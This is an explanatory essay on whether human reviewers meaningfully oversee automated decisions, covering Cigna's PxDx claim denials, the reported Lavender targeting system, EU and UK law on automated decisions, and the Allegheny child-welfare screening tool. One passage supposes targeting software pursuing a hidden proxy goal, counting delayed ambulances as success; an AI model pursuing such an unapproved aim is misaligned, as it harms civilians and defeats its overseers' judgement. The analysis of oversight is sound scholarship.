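In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system that the American health insurer Cigna had used for more than a decade. Cigna drew up a list of tests and treatments and the illnesses for which it would cover each one. If the procedure and diagnosis on a claim don't match the list, software marks the claim for refusal and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former Cigna doctors said they signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said it took ten seconds to sign fifty.

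Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours, less than a third of what one full-time doctor works in two months. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for about 70 doctors. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, refused 121,000 claims in January and February. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

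Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the right diagnosis codes. It added that the reviews happen after treatment, so nobody is refused care. The company did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Its account of fast approvals may well be true, but it does not explain the refusals. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. It estimated in an internal presentation that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead to 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, and it then added the test.

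Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, defended it as a way to save money. A refusal normally passes through a nurse and a medical director and can cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the claims themselves, so Cigna used to pay small claims without reviewing them. Muney said that having doctors review each refusal would be inefficient, and that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unneeded care. This is the operational continuity argument, but his own figures weaken it. If Cigna had to review each small claim properly, it would probably go back to paying most of them. The quick signature therefore made it profitable to refuse claims that would have been too expensive to review properly.

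The result of the removal test for theatre depends on the law. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Without such a rule, Cigna could drop the signature and refuse exactly the same claims, but where the rule applies, it needs the signature to refuse them. So the doctors had almost no influence over which claims Cigna refused, but their signatures may have allowed it to refuse hundreds of thousands.

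Muney and other former executives pointed out that patients can appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose employer's health plan Cigna managed, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, which only a test could have shown. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. But Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so even if every appeal succeeded, 285,000 of 300,000 refusals would stand.

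Nobody has published the share of those refusals that were wrong. In a letter to Cigna that ProPublica later reported, a member of Congress cited a reversal rate of about 80% for certain refusals of prior authorisation, which is permission sought before treatment. That rate can't be assumed to apply to PxDx, because those refusals involved a different kind of claim and patients may appeal mainly when their case is strong. Outside doctors could estimate the share of wrong PxDx refusals by checking a random sample against the patients' files.

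### The lawsuit and California's new law

Patients are suing Cigna in a federal court in California. In the *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), they object to the denial of thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". According to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025), the judge let the suit continue in March 2025 but dismissed the claims for denied benefits because the patients had not alleged enough facts, though they could amend those claims. An insurer can deny someone a proper review without owing them the money, and the patients have to prove each separately.

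The *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp Joint Stipulation* (2026) records that by August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and the parties had agreed to share witness interviews with a similar case in Connecticut. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October the patients asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people, arguing that no other way of handling the case was realistic. Few people would sue over a bill of a few hundred dollars, so a company that makes decisions in bulk may only have to answer for them in class actions.

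California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, reserves decisions about medical necessity for licensed doctors and other qualified clinicians. Insurers may use software to help with a review, but not to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Requiring a clinician to decide would have changed nothing at Cigna, where a doctor already signed every refusal. But the law also requires the clinician to consider the patient's medical history and circumstances, which a doctor who never opens the file cannot do. On a natural reading, SB 1120 would therefore have prohibited the 1.2-second review.

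SB 1120 might not have stopped Cigna's rapid denials, though. California already required insurers to conduct a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims, and a former state insurance commissioner told ProPublica that reviews lasting seconds could hardly comply. The public learned of the 1.2-second figure from Cigna's internal records and former staff. SB 1120 sets no minimum time, and a regulator who sees only signed letters cannot tell whether a doctor read the case or only clicked to sign. The same difficulty arises under European rules on automated decisions. Regulators would have a better chance of enforcing SB 1120 if insurers had to report the time spent per case and how often their doctors caught planted errors.

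### Twenty seconds for a name

The most disputed report of a quick sign-off comes from the war in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and its sister outlet Local Call, is based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said a program called Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program had learned from data on known members and searched for the same features, such as communication patterns, in everyone else. People with ratings above a threshold became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at the peak.

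About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90% had links to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One senior officer, "B.", said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, handled dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He checked only that the target had a man's voice, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks and a woman on the list was probably a mistake. A separate assessment of expected civilian deaths came before the strike.

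This check of the target's sex could catch only one kind of error. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. The voice on the phone was then male, so the wrong man passed the check. In a seeded-error test with the files of civilian men, an officer who followed the procedure perfectly would catch none of them. An extra minute per name could have helped only if the officer used it to check something other than the target's sex.

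The hand-checked sample was a more serious form of human control, because the army used it to check the system's accuracy before relying on it. But the result applied only to the threshold used at the time. B. said that on days with too few targets, officers attacked people with lower ratings, and that a looser definition of a Hamas operative included police officers and civil defence workers. A lower threshold normally produces more errors, and the officers did not mention a second sample. Even at 90% accuracy, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people who did not belong on it.

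The Israeli military denies most of this. In *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (The Guardian, 2024), it said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The officers' accounts are compatible with those directives, since an army can require an examination that its staff do not carry out, but they contradict the claim that the military uses no predictive system. To dispute that claim, +972 Magazine cites footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of a military data science centre described a system that ranks people by their likeness to known militants. The footage supports the claim that such a tool existed, but it can't show how officers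 used it after October 2023.

Outsiders have not been able to check the rest. Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify the unnamed sources, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the systems. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) cites the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who say such tools are only a "very preliminary" part of targeting. The officers' accounts are also hard to reconcile on timing. Permission to rely on Lavender reportedly came about two weeks into the war, but one officer said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. Several officers said reviewers checked only the target's sex, while the figure of 20 seconds seems to come from B. alone.

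Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. If that is right, a reviewer who trusted the tools would have had to check their output more carefully than usual to avoid mistakes.

### Rules that count the person

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not say how long a judgement must take or what the person must know, and it does not require a human to approve every strike. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* defends this flexibility on the ground that appropriate judgement depends on the system and on whether people want control for the sake of safety, responsibility or dignity. A ship's gun that shoots down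 incoming missiles does need different oversight from a list of people to bomb, but an officer who thinks 20 seconds is too short cannot cite the directive's phrase in support.

The directive also concerns weapons, and a program that recommends names is not itself a weapon, so a tool like Lavender could fall outside it. Ordinary military doctrine would still apply. Global Security Review points to an American army manual that gives commanders final authority to approve targets, and says that analysts verify the intelligence and lawyers review it. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues for holding the Defense Department to "meaningful human control" instead. That standard is more demanding only if "meaningful" covers what the person can find out, as well as their rank and place in the process.

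United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons have the same gap. A group of government experts has spent years on a draft, known as the rolling text, and is due to report to a treaty conference in November 2026, but there is still no treaty. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the talks must consider whether the people using military AI can exercise appropriate judgement, as well as whether the AI is biased. Hehir's *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (2026) explains that the International Committee of the Red Cross and many campaign groups want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. But if "autonomous" means that no human approves the strike, a 20-second approval would be enough to keep a system outside the ban, just as a doctor's click at Cigna was enough to meet a legal requirement to involve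 a doctor.

### Approving an unknown aim

More time for review would not satisfy Uri Maoz, a cognitive neuroscientist. In *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra*, the Italian version of his essay, Maoz (2026) calls human intervention in an AI-driven war an illusion because people do not fully understand how AI works internally. He describes an "intention gap" between what a system calculates and what its overseer can understand before approving a strike.

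For example, an officer might ask software which of two bridges to destroy. Both are lawful targets, and the software recommends the northern one, predicting a high chance of success. The officer confirms that the bridge carries military supplies and approves. But the software may be counting any delay to traffic as success, including delay to ambulances. The officer has then approved an aim they would have rejected, and studying the bridge for longer would not reveal this. The software fails Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, since it does not respond to the officer's reasons. Maoz wants more research on how AI systems work internally, together with methods from the study of human intentions.

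The reports about Lavender describe a similar gap. A source who had worked with its developers said they had trained it partly on data from employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. An officer approving a name would have thought the target was a fighter, while the software was finding people who communicated like ministry staff. The officer needed to know what the developers had counted as a "Hamas operative", which a page of documentation could have explained without any brain science.

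The Cigna case shows that understanding a system is not enough either. PxDx was a list of permitted pairs of procedures and diagnoses, which is about as easy to understand as software gets. Cigna's doctors could know exactly what it was designed to do and still approve denials without learning anything about the patient.

*Measure what the machine does, not what it means*, a direct reply to Maoz, objects to talk of intentions. It argues that AI systems are statistical tools, and that militaries should test each part of a targeting system for errors, publish the results, and use the system only if it does better than the existing human process. An officer who fires a cruise missile needs to know how well it works and when it fails, but does not need to understand its guidance software. The officer is accountable for deciding to use it.

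This argument is convincing about accountability, but it depends heavily on the tests, which can reveal a harm only if they measure it. If the testers of the bridge software measured only whether the bridge fell, the software would score well and go on delaying ambulances. The army that reportedly adopted Lavender knew its error rate, but the officers' account includes no comparison with the older human process, no new test after each change of threshold, and no one with the authority to say that one wrong name in ten was too many.

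### Speed, consistency and the human baseline

Military defenders of AI first point to its speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign in Iran, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, according to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*. He also said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. The Cipher Brief's *The limits of human oversight at machine speed* argues that a force that waits for human approval will always be slower than an enemy whose machines act without it. That argument is strong for stopping an incoming missile, and the article limits it to certain kinds of decision. It has little force for striking a man asleep at home, where most of the reported Lavender strikes took place, because an officer could have spent an hour on his file without giving any enemy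 machine an advantage.

Time pressure also seems to make people more likely to accept bad advice. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) describes a study from the Wharton business school in which a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that people followed faulty AI. If a quarter of people would follow it without a limit, tripling the odds would raise that to half. War Room, an online journal of the US Army War College, predicts that officers who can't keep up will bundle decisions and defer to the machine. Cigna's doctors already worked this way, signing fifty refusals at a time.

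B. himself makes the argument from consistency, saying he trusted a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". He and everyone around him had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and grief can distort judgement. But by the officers' own account, people under the same pressure decided how low to set the threshold and how many civilian deaths to accept. Software can apply a vengeful policy as consistently as a careful one, and it can repeat one mistake thousands of times, which officers working separately would be less likely to do.

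The defenders' best reply compares AI with unaided humans, who also make terrible mistakes. On the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike destroyed a school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. *Measure what the machine does, not what it means* points out that analysts, lawyers and commanders had all approved the target, although public satellite images showed a sports field next to the building. It suggests that a simple program to flag outdated intelligence would probably have caught the error. Palantir, which makes the American military's Maven targeting system, has since added a similar check, according to *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026). The United States has not disclosed whether AI helped to select the school, so the case is clearer evidence against careless human approval than against AI.

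Without records of which strikes used AI, nobody can calculate an error rate for AI-assisted strikes or show that it is lower than the human rate. Hehir reports that when journalists and others pressed the American government about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had played a part.

Comparing error rates alone can also mislead, because a process with a lower error rate can still wrongly mark many more people for attack if it produces more targets. Arab News reports that with AI, Israeli analysts went from producing about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day. At that pace, if one in ten were wrong, they would produce 50 wrong targets in five days, about as many as the old process would have produced in a year if every target had been wrong.

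### What the signature was good for

The signatures added little or nothing to accuracy in either case, but later checks sometimes work better. Keating describes an American plan in 2026 to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had misidentified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Someone discovered the mistake when military planes were already in the air. The press reports do not explain how, so it is unclear which safeguard worked.

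Signatures matter more for liability, but the person who signs does not always take the blame. The patients suing two Cigna companies have named no doctor as a defendant, so the doctors are not moral crumple zones in that lawsuit, although reporters did publish some of their names. The Israeli military's reply is more likely to turn its officers into moral crumple zones. If its directives require an independent examination of every target, an officer who took 20 seconds broke the rules, and the blame shifts to that officer from the commanders who, according to the officers, told them to work that way.

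The effect of a signature on public acceptance is harder to measure. Van Terheyden's letter carried a doctor's name, and he became suspicious partly because he was a doctor himself. Most patients were expected to pay, but the small sums and the trouble of appealing might be enough to explain that. An insurer or regulator could test this by sending some patients a letter stating that software had compared two codes and no doctor had read their file, then counting the appeals.

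Public trust in human decision-makers in war owes a good deal to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 declined to report an apparent American missile attack as real. Keating suggests that people have someone like him in mind when they ask for a human in the loop. Petrov had a single alarm to judge. It showed five missiles, and he knew that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands, so he had an independent reason to doubt the computer. B. had dozens of names to review each day, with a recording of a man's voice to go on.

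## What European and British law count as real human involvement

Cigna's refusals would have met a rule that only required a person in the process, because a doctor had signed each one. European lawmakers, regulators and courts have spent years working on rules that such a signature would not satisfy. Most of the case law concerns Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

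The right has exceptions. A company may let software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person get a human to intervene, state their view and contest the decision. People subject to such decisions can also demand meaningful information about the logic behind them.

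Whether the article applies depends on the word "solely". European regulators' guidelines, last revised in 2018, say a company cannot avoid the article just by having someone click to approve decisions. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on court cases about Uber, explains that a person's involvement counts only if it is more than symbolic and the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* adds that regulators expect the reviewer to be able to weigh all the relevant data. Cigna's doctors had the authority and the medical training, but they would still fail this test if, as the former doctors said, they never opened the files.

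### When the score is the decision

A bank can employ a competent clerk and still leave the clerk nothing to decide. SCHUFA, a German company, sells lenders scores that predict how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after receiving an unfavourable SCHUFA report. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

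In December 2023 the EU's highest court rejected SCHUFA's argument. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to deal with someone (CJEU, 2023).

Article 22 applies only to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to cover the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that software alone had calculated this one. The effect was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the result rests on this factual finding about how banks behave. A score that lenders treated as one factor among several might fall outside the article.

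The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score. The bank could not explain the score either, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates it.

This reasoning resembles the removal test for theatre. The judges relied on how closely refusals followed low scores, and did not examine how carefully anyone at the bank had read OQ's file. Like an override rate, that measure does not show whether the staff were careless or the score was very accurate, but the difference hardly matters for OQ. In either case the score settled her application, and she could not challenge it without knowing what it was based on.

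The judgment still allows credit scoring, but Article 22 prohibits such a score unless an exception applies. The judges left the German court to check whether national law provided a valid one. They also called the article a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. An authority should therefore be able to act against a lender before any applicant complains.

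### Two employees in Kraków

The SCHUFA case involved one company that scored and another that refused. When a single company does both, the outcome depends on what its own staff do with the software's output. A group of London drivers brought this question to the Dutch courts after Uber deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud without speaking to them first. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, reports Uber's account that software flagged possible fraud and two members of a risk team then investigated under set protocols. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, both employees had to agree before a driver lost the account. In 2021 the lower court accepted this as human involvement.

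The Amsterdam Court of Appeal was not persuaded that Uber's staff had real involvement in deactivating drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber said its team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand, but failed to show that this was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for drivers the team had contacted before making a temporary block permanent. It therefore treated the deactivations as solely automated. Turner (2023), a barrister who assisted the drivers' side, singles out the rejection of Uber's "humans in the loop" as a significant part of the ruling.

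Requiring two reviewers to agree, though on paper a stronger safeguard than most approval steps, adds little if both follow a protocol that treats the software's flag as proof, or if each assumes the other has read the file. The court did not need to find that this had happened in Kraków, because Uber had the records and could not show that its reviewers had done more than confirm the flag. This matters because people in the drivers' position cannot know how long a reviewer in another country spent on their case.

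The rulings on Uber, and a linked one on the ride-hailing company Ola, largely granted the drivers' requests for information. Metikoš explains that the companies had to disclose the factors they considered and their overall weight, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. Trade secrecy did not justify withholding everything. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records a further ruling that October that Uber had failed to comply and owed €584,000 in penalty payments.

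But the appeal judges held that this right to an explanation covers only decisions that software makes alone. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can be crucial even when a person formally makes the decision, and notes that Austria's data protection authority granted an explanation in such a case in 2020. The Dutch reading gives companies a second reason to add a human reviewer, because if the review counts as real involvement, the company avoids both the prohibition and this duty to explain. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has since created a separate right to an explanation for many high-risk decisions, including those where a person makes the final decision.

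### Understanding, doubting and stopping the system

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Software that scores people's creditworthiness is high-risk. The article sets out what an overseer must be able to do:

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to notice when it goes wrong. A loan clerk might need to know that the model has seen few self-employed applicants.
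- Stay aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly. A score may mean that eight in a hundred similar applicants default, which is not a finding that this applicant is unreliable.
- Disregard, override or reverse the output in a particular case.
- Intervene in the system's operation or stop it.

The Act also requires the organisations that deploy these systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, because a stop button is no use to a clerk whose manager forbids using it. Poland's job centres show why both duties are needed. From 2014 to 2019 they used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers had the formal power to change the category, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which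 monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. But the advisers had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

An overseer who has every ability on the list may still not want to use them. The EDPS describes experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending received recommendations either from a system designed to reduce bias or from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Article 14 covers the power and knowledge that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight, but a right to override the system does little to help an applicant if the overseer shares the employer's reasons for refusing.

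Banks do not have to comply with these duties yet. The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and until August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by safety rules.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, explain why a person can be in the loop without overseeing anything. They compare a human in the loop to a gate and a human on the loop to a switch, and they count as overseers only people on the loop who are prepared and able to step in. A clerk who approves everything is a gate, because no letter can leave without the click, but is not supervising the software. Baum and Laux argue that the wording of Article 22 concerns whether a human was present in the decision chain, while Article 14 concerns whether the human was effective. In practice the two articles are closer,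 because the regulators' guidelines and the Amsterdam ruling already require more than presence under Article 22.

The same clerk may have to approve each letter and watch for faults in the model. Baum and Laux see this as a design problem, because a person who keeps a process moving has less critical distance from it. They suggest that someone independent, such as the bank's credit officer, review the overall pattern of decisions.

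The EDPS makes a different distinction, which it says is not a legal interpretation. It calls oversight meaningful when a person takes an active part that improves decisions, rather than completing a formality, and effective when it tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm. The definitions overlap, but "meaningful" mainly describes the person's position and "effective" describes the results. A clerk with ample time and full authority is in a meaningful position, but will miss an error if the file contains only the wrong income figure that the software also used, and the oversight will not be effective. The paper advises organisations to treat a system as if it were operating by itself when their staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

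### The British test

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or likely behaviour. Credit scoring is profiling, so the more directly a score leads to a refusal, the harder it will be for a bank to show that its clerk was meaningfully involved. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement.

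The Act therefore writes into statute the requirement that human involvement be real, which EU law leaves to guidelines and judges. But failing the test has milder consequences in Britain. British organisations may now generally let software take significant decisions alone, provided that they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health information. A British bank whose clerk has no real influence on decisions is therefore not breaking a general prohibition, but it does break the law if it withholds those safeguards on the pretext that a human made the decision.

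In AI guidance written before the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, says reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, should consider all the available data, and should not apply the software's advice routinely. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they really assessed its output, the decisions may count as solely automated. Under the guidance, organisations should also keep records of automated decisions and of whether a challenge changed them. The Act sets no maximum caseload, so the number of cases matters only because it affects how much time reviewers have for each.

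### A clerk with 200 cases a day

Suppose a clerk at a bank in the EU receives 200 loan applications a day, each with a recommendation from the bank's software. An eight-hour day allows 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each. If it takes ten minutes to read an application properly, the review looks like a token check. But if the software recommends refusing only 40, the clerk could spend ten minutes on each of those and 30 seconds on each of the other 160. Applicants who get their loan have little to complain about, so this could be real involvement in the decisions that do harm. If the software recommended 100 refusals, reading them properly would take nearly 17 hours.

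The caseload is therefore a reason to examine the bank's records, but it does not prove a breach. Computer logs can show how long the clerk had each refusal open and whether they looked at the payslips. Written instructions can show whether the clerk may depart from the score. Performance targets are also relevant. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, many officials sent automated debt notices without proper review, partly because, according to the EDPS, targets rewarded volume over accuracy. If the bank's clerk closed refusals in 20 seconds without opening the payslips, an applicant would have strong evidence that no human had decided.

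A high rate of agreement with the software would be weaker evidence, for the same reason as a low override rate. The EDPS cites an outside audit that found police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses domestic violence risk, in 95% of cases. A seeded-error test would give the bank better evidence. Airports already use one, in which software inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray scans of luggage and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. If the bank planted 40 wrong refusals over a month and the clerk reversed two, the bank could hardly claim that the clerk was an effective check.

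If the review turns out to be a token, the decisions count as solely automated. The bank must then show that an exception applies, most likely that the decision was necessary for the loan contract. It must also explain the logic to applicants who ask, and let applicants contest the result with a human reviewer. From December 2027 it will also have to meet the AI Act's oversight duties. If the bank buys its scores from a company like SCHUFA and draws strongly on them, that company is taking automated decisions too and needs its own exception. Giving the clerk more time would help the company only if the bank then relied less on the score.

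A refused applicant can complain to the data protection authority or sue the bank. The CJEU confirmed that courts may fully review the authority's decision. To sue the bank, the applicant would need evidence that the bank holds, but a judge who followed the Amsterdam ruling would expect the bank to show that its review was real. The clerk also has an interest, because applicants are likely to blame the clerk. Under the GDPR, the right to complain belongs to the person whose data the bank uses, so a clerk cannot complain in an applicant's place, but the AI Act will let anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement report it to the supervising authority.

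Few people would go to court over one loan, so group actions are important. WIE International, a Dutch foundation, is suing Uber on behalf of drivers in seven countries. According to WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of its 2026 summons, Uber's software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human involvement, in breach of Article 22. Consultants working for the foundation estimate that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset earned less per hour as a result, losing an average of €7,508 a year. These are one side's allegations, but they show that a claim under Article 22 can be about money as well as information.

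### Whether the duty itself produces theatre

Critics argue that duties like these create the token reviewers they are meant to prevent, because a company required to involve a human will look for the cheapest one who satisfies the rule. Green made this case against policies for government algorithms. In Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto raise a similar objection to EU technology law in general. They write that Article 14 presumes "almost superhuman capacities" in overseers, who may have to monitor systems they do not fully understand. They also suspect that lawmakers trust humans mainly because human flaws are familiar, which could keep bad human decisions in place where automated ones would be better.

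Others accept the duties but doubt that people can fulfil them. According to the World Economic Forum article, a regulation can guarantee that a person has the chance to intervene, but not that they can still tell when to do so. The article calls oversight by people who have lost that ability "compliance theatre". Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, criticise current rules for assuming that people are already capable of oversight and for providing no way to develop that capacity. They propose teaching it at every stage of education, but have not yet tested whether such teaching works.

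The Uber ruling is the best evidence for the other side. Without Article 22, the drivers could not have argued that a token review left them subject to an unlawful kind of decision, or used that argument to obtain an explanation. Uber gained nothing from a review that failed to convince the judges. A legal duty produces theatre mainly when companies expect nobody to examine what their reviewers do.

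Many companies may reasonably expect that. OQ complained in October 2018 and waited more than five years for the judgment, after which the German court still had to finish her case. The first court to hear the case against Uber had accepted its process. Suppose real review would cost the bank €100,000 a year in extra staff, and its managers fear a penalty the size of Uber's €584,000. On cost alone, they would hire the staff only if they put the yearly chance of that penalty above about one in six. Authorities can impose much larger fines under the GDPR, but the threat of a large fine has little effect on a company that does not expect an investigation.

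Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring evidence of how well reviewers perform. The EDPS describes a proposal by Laux, one of the two researchers behind the gate-and-switch distinction, called institutionalised distrust, which assumes that overseers may be mistaken or biased. Organisations would have to justify a system before using it, rotate the people who oversee it, and test their oversight and publish the results. Test results are harder to fake than a signature, but a bank that wrote its own planted files could make them easy to spot, so an outside auditor should choose them.

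A human can also listen to an applicant, which error rates don't measure. Article 22's safeguards let people give their side, but the Uber drivers never had that chance. A driver who can explain a suspicious trip adds a fact that neither the software nor the team in Kraków had, and that rereading the file would not have revealed. Hearings take staff time only when someone objects, as with appeals against platform decisions, so they remain practical when software makes thousands of decisions a day. But they help only people who object, and Cigna expected 95% of its patients not to. A bank could encourage more objections by printing the main facts behind the score in the refusal letter, where an applicant would notice a wrong income figure.

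## Reviewers who change outcomes, and how they lose the skill

Cigna's doctors had almost no influence on the refusals they signed. Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better when their software went wrong, and the county's records give some idea of why.

### The Allegheny hotline

When someone calls the hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. The screener knows what the caller said and can look up hundreds of facts about the family in government databases, including earlier child-welfare cases and criminal records. In August 2016 the county added a tool that condenses those records into a score from 1 to 20. The tool predicts how likely each child is to be removed from home and how likely each is to be reported again. The screener sees only the highest score among the children on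 the call. A removal score of 18 or more makes the call a "mandatory screen-in", which a screener can turn down only with a supervisor's approval.

The county later discovered that some live database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool could score a family with a long history as if it had none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far too low or too high. The fault was in effect an unplanned seeded-error test on reviewers who did not know about it, and nobody could ethically have run such a test on purpose. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what each score should have been and compared it with what the screeners saw and did. They studied 11,802 cases from 2015 to 2017, leaving out calls that the law required the county to investigate, calls about families already under investigation and calls without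 a score.

The screeners did use the tool. They sent about 45% of calls for investigation before and after it was introduced, but they chose different calls. Of the calls that deserved the mandatory label, they sent 58% before and 71% after.

They were also good at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent on almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. They sent on calls that should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever the displayed score, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

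The screeners caught many scores that were too low, but they were less good at noticing scores that were too high. They sent 66% of all calls labelled mandatory for investigation, and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Below the highest scores, an inflated score made little difference to how often they investigated. Following a false alarm is less serious than missing a case of abuse, but it still puts a family through an investigation.

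A "correct" score in this study is the one the tool would have displayed without the fault, which could still be wrong about the child. The decisions social workers made after visiting the families are a better check. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they opened a case after more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low, and after 15% of the others. The screeners had therefore found families that social workers also thought needed help.

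De-Arteaga and colleagues think the main reason is that screeners could still open the original records, which contained the history that the tool had missed. They had time to read the records and had learned to do so before the tool existed. The tool also showed a number without reasons. An explanation might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to open the records. The study cannot separate these causes. But independent information must have mattered a great deal, because even a careful screener could not have found the missing history from only the score and an uninformative call.

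The study found little change in racial disparities. After the tool arrived, screeners sent on slightly fewer calls about Black children and slightly more about white children. In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions with those the tool would have made alone, and concluded that the screeners had narrowed the racial gap. Both findings can be true, because if the tool's scores were more unequal than the screeners' old decisions, screeners who corrected for this could have kept the overall gap about the same. A narrower gap does not show that decisions about individual children were more accurate.

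Evidence of this kind is rare. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies with artificial tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real work.

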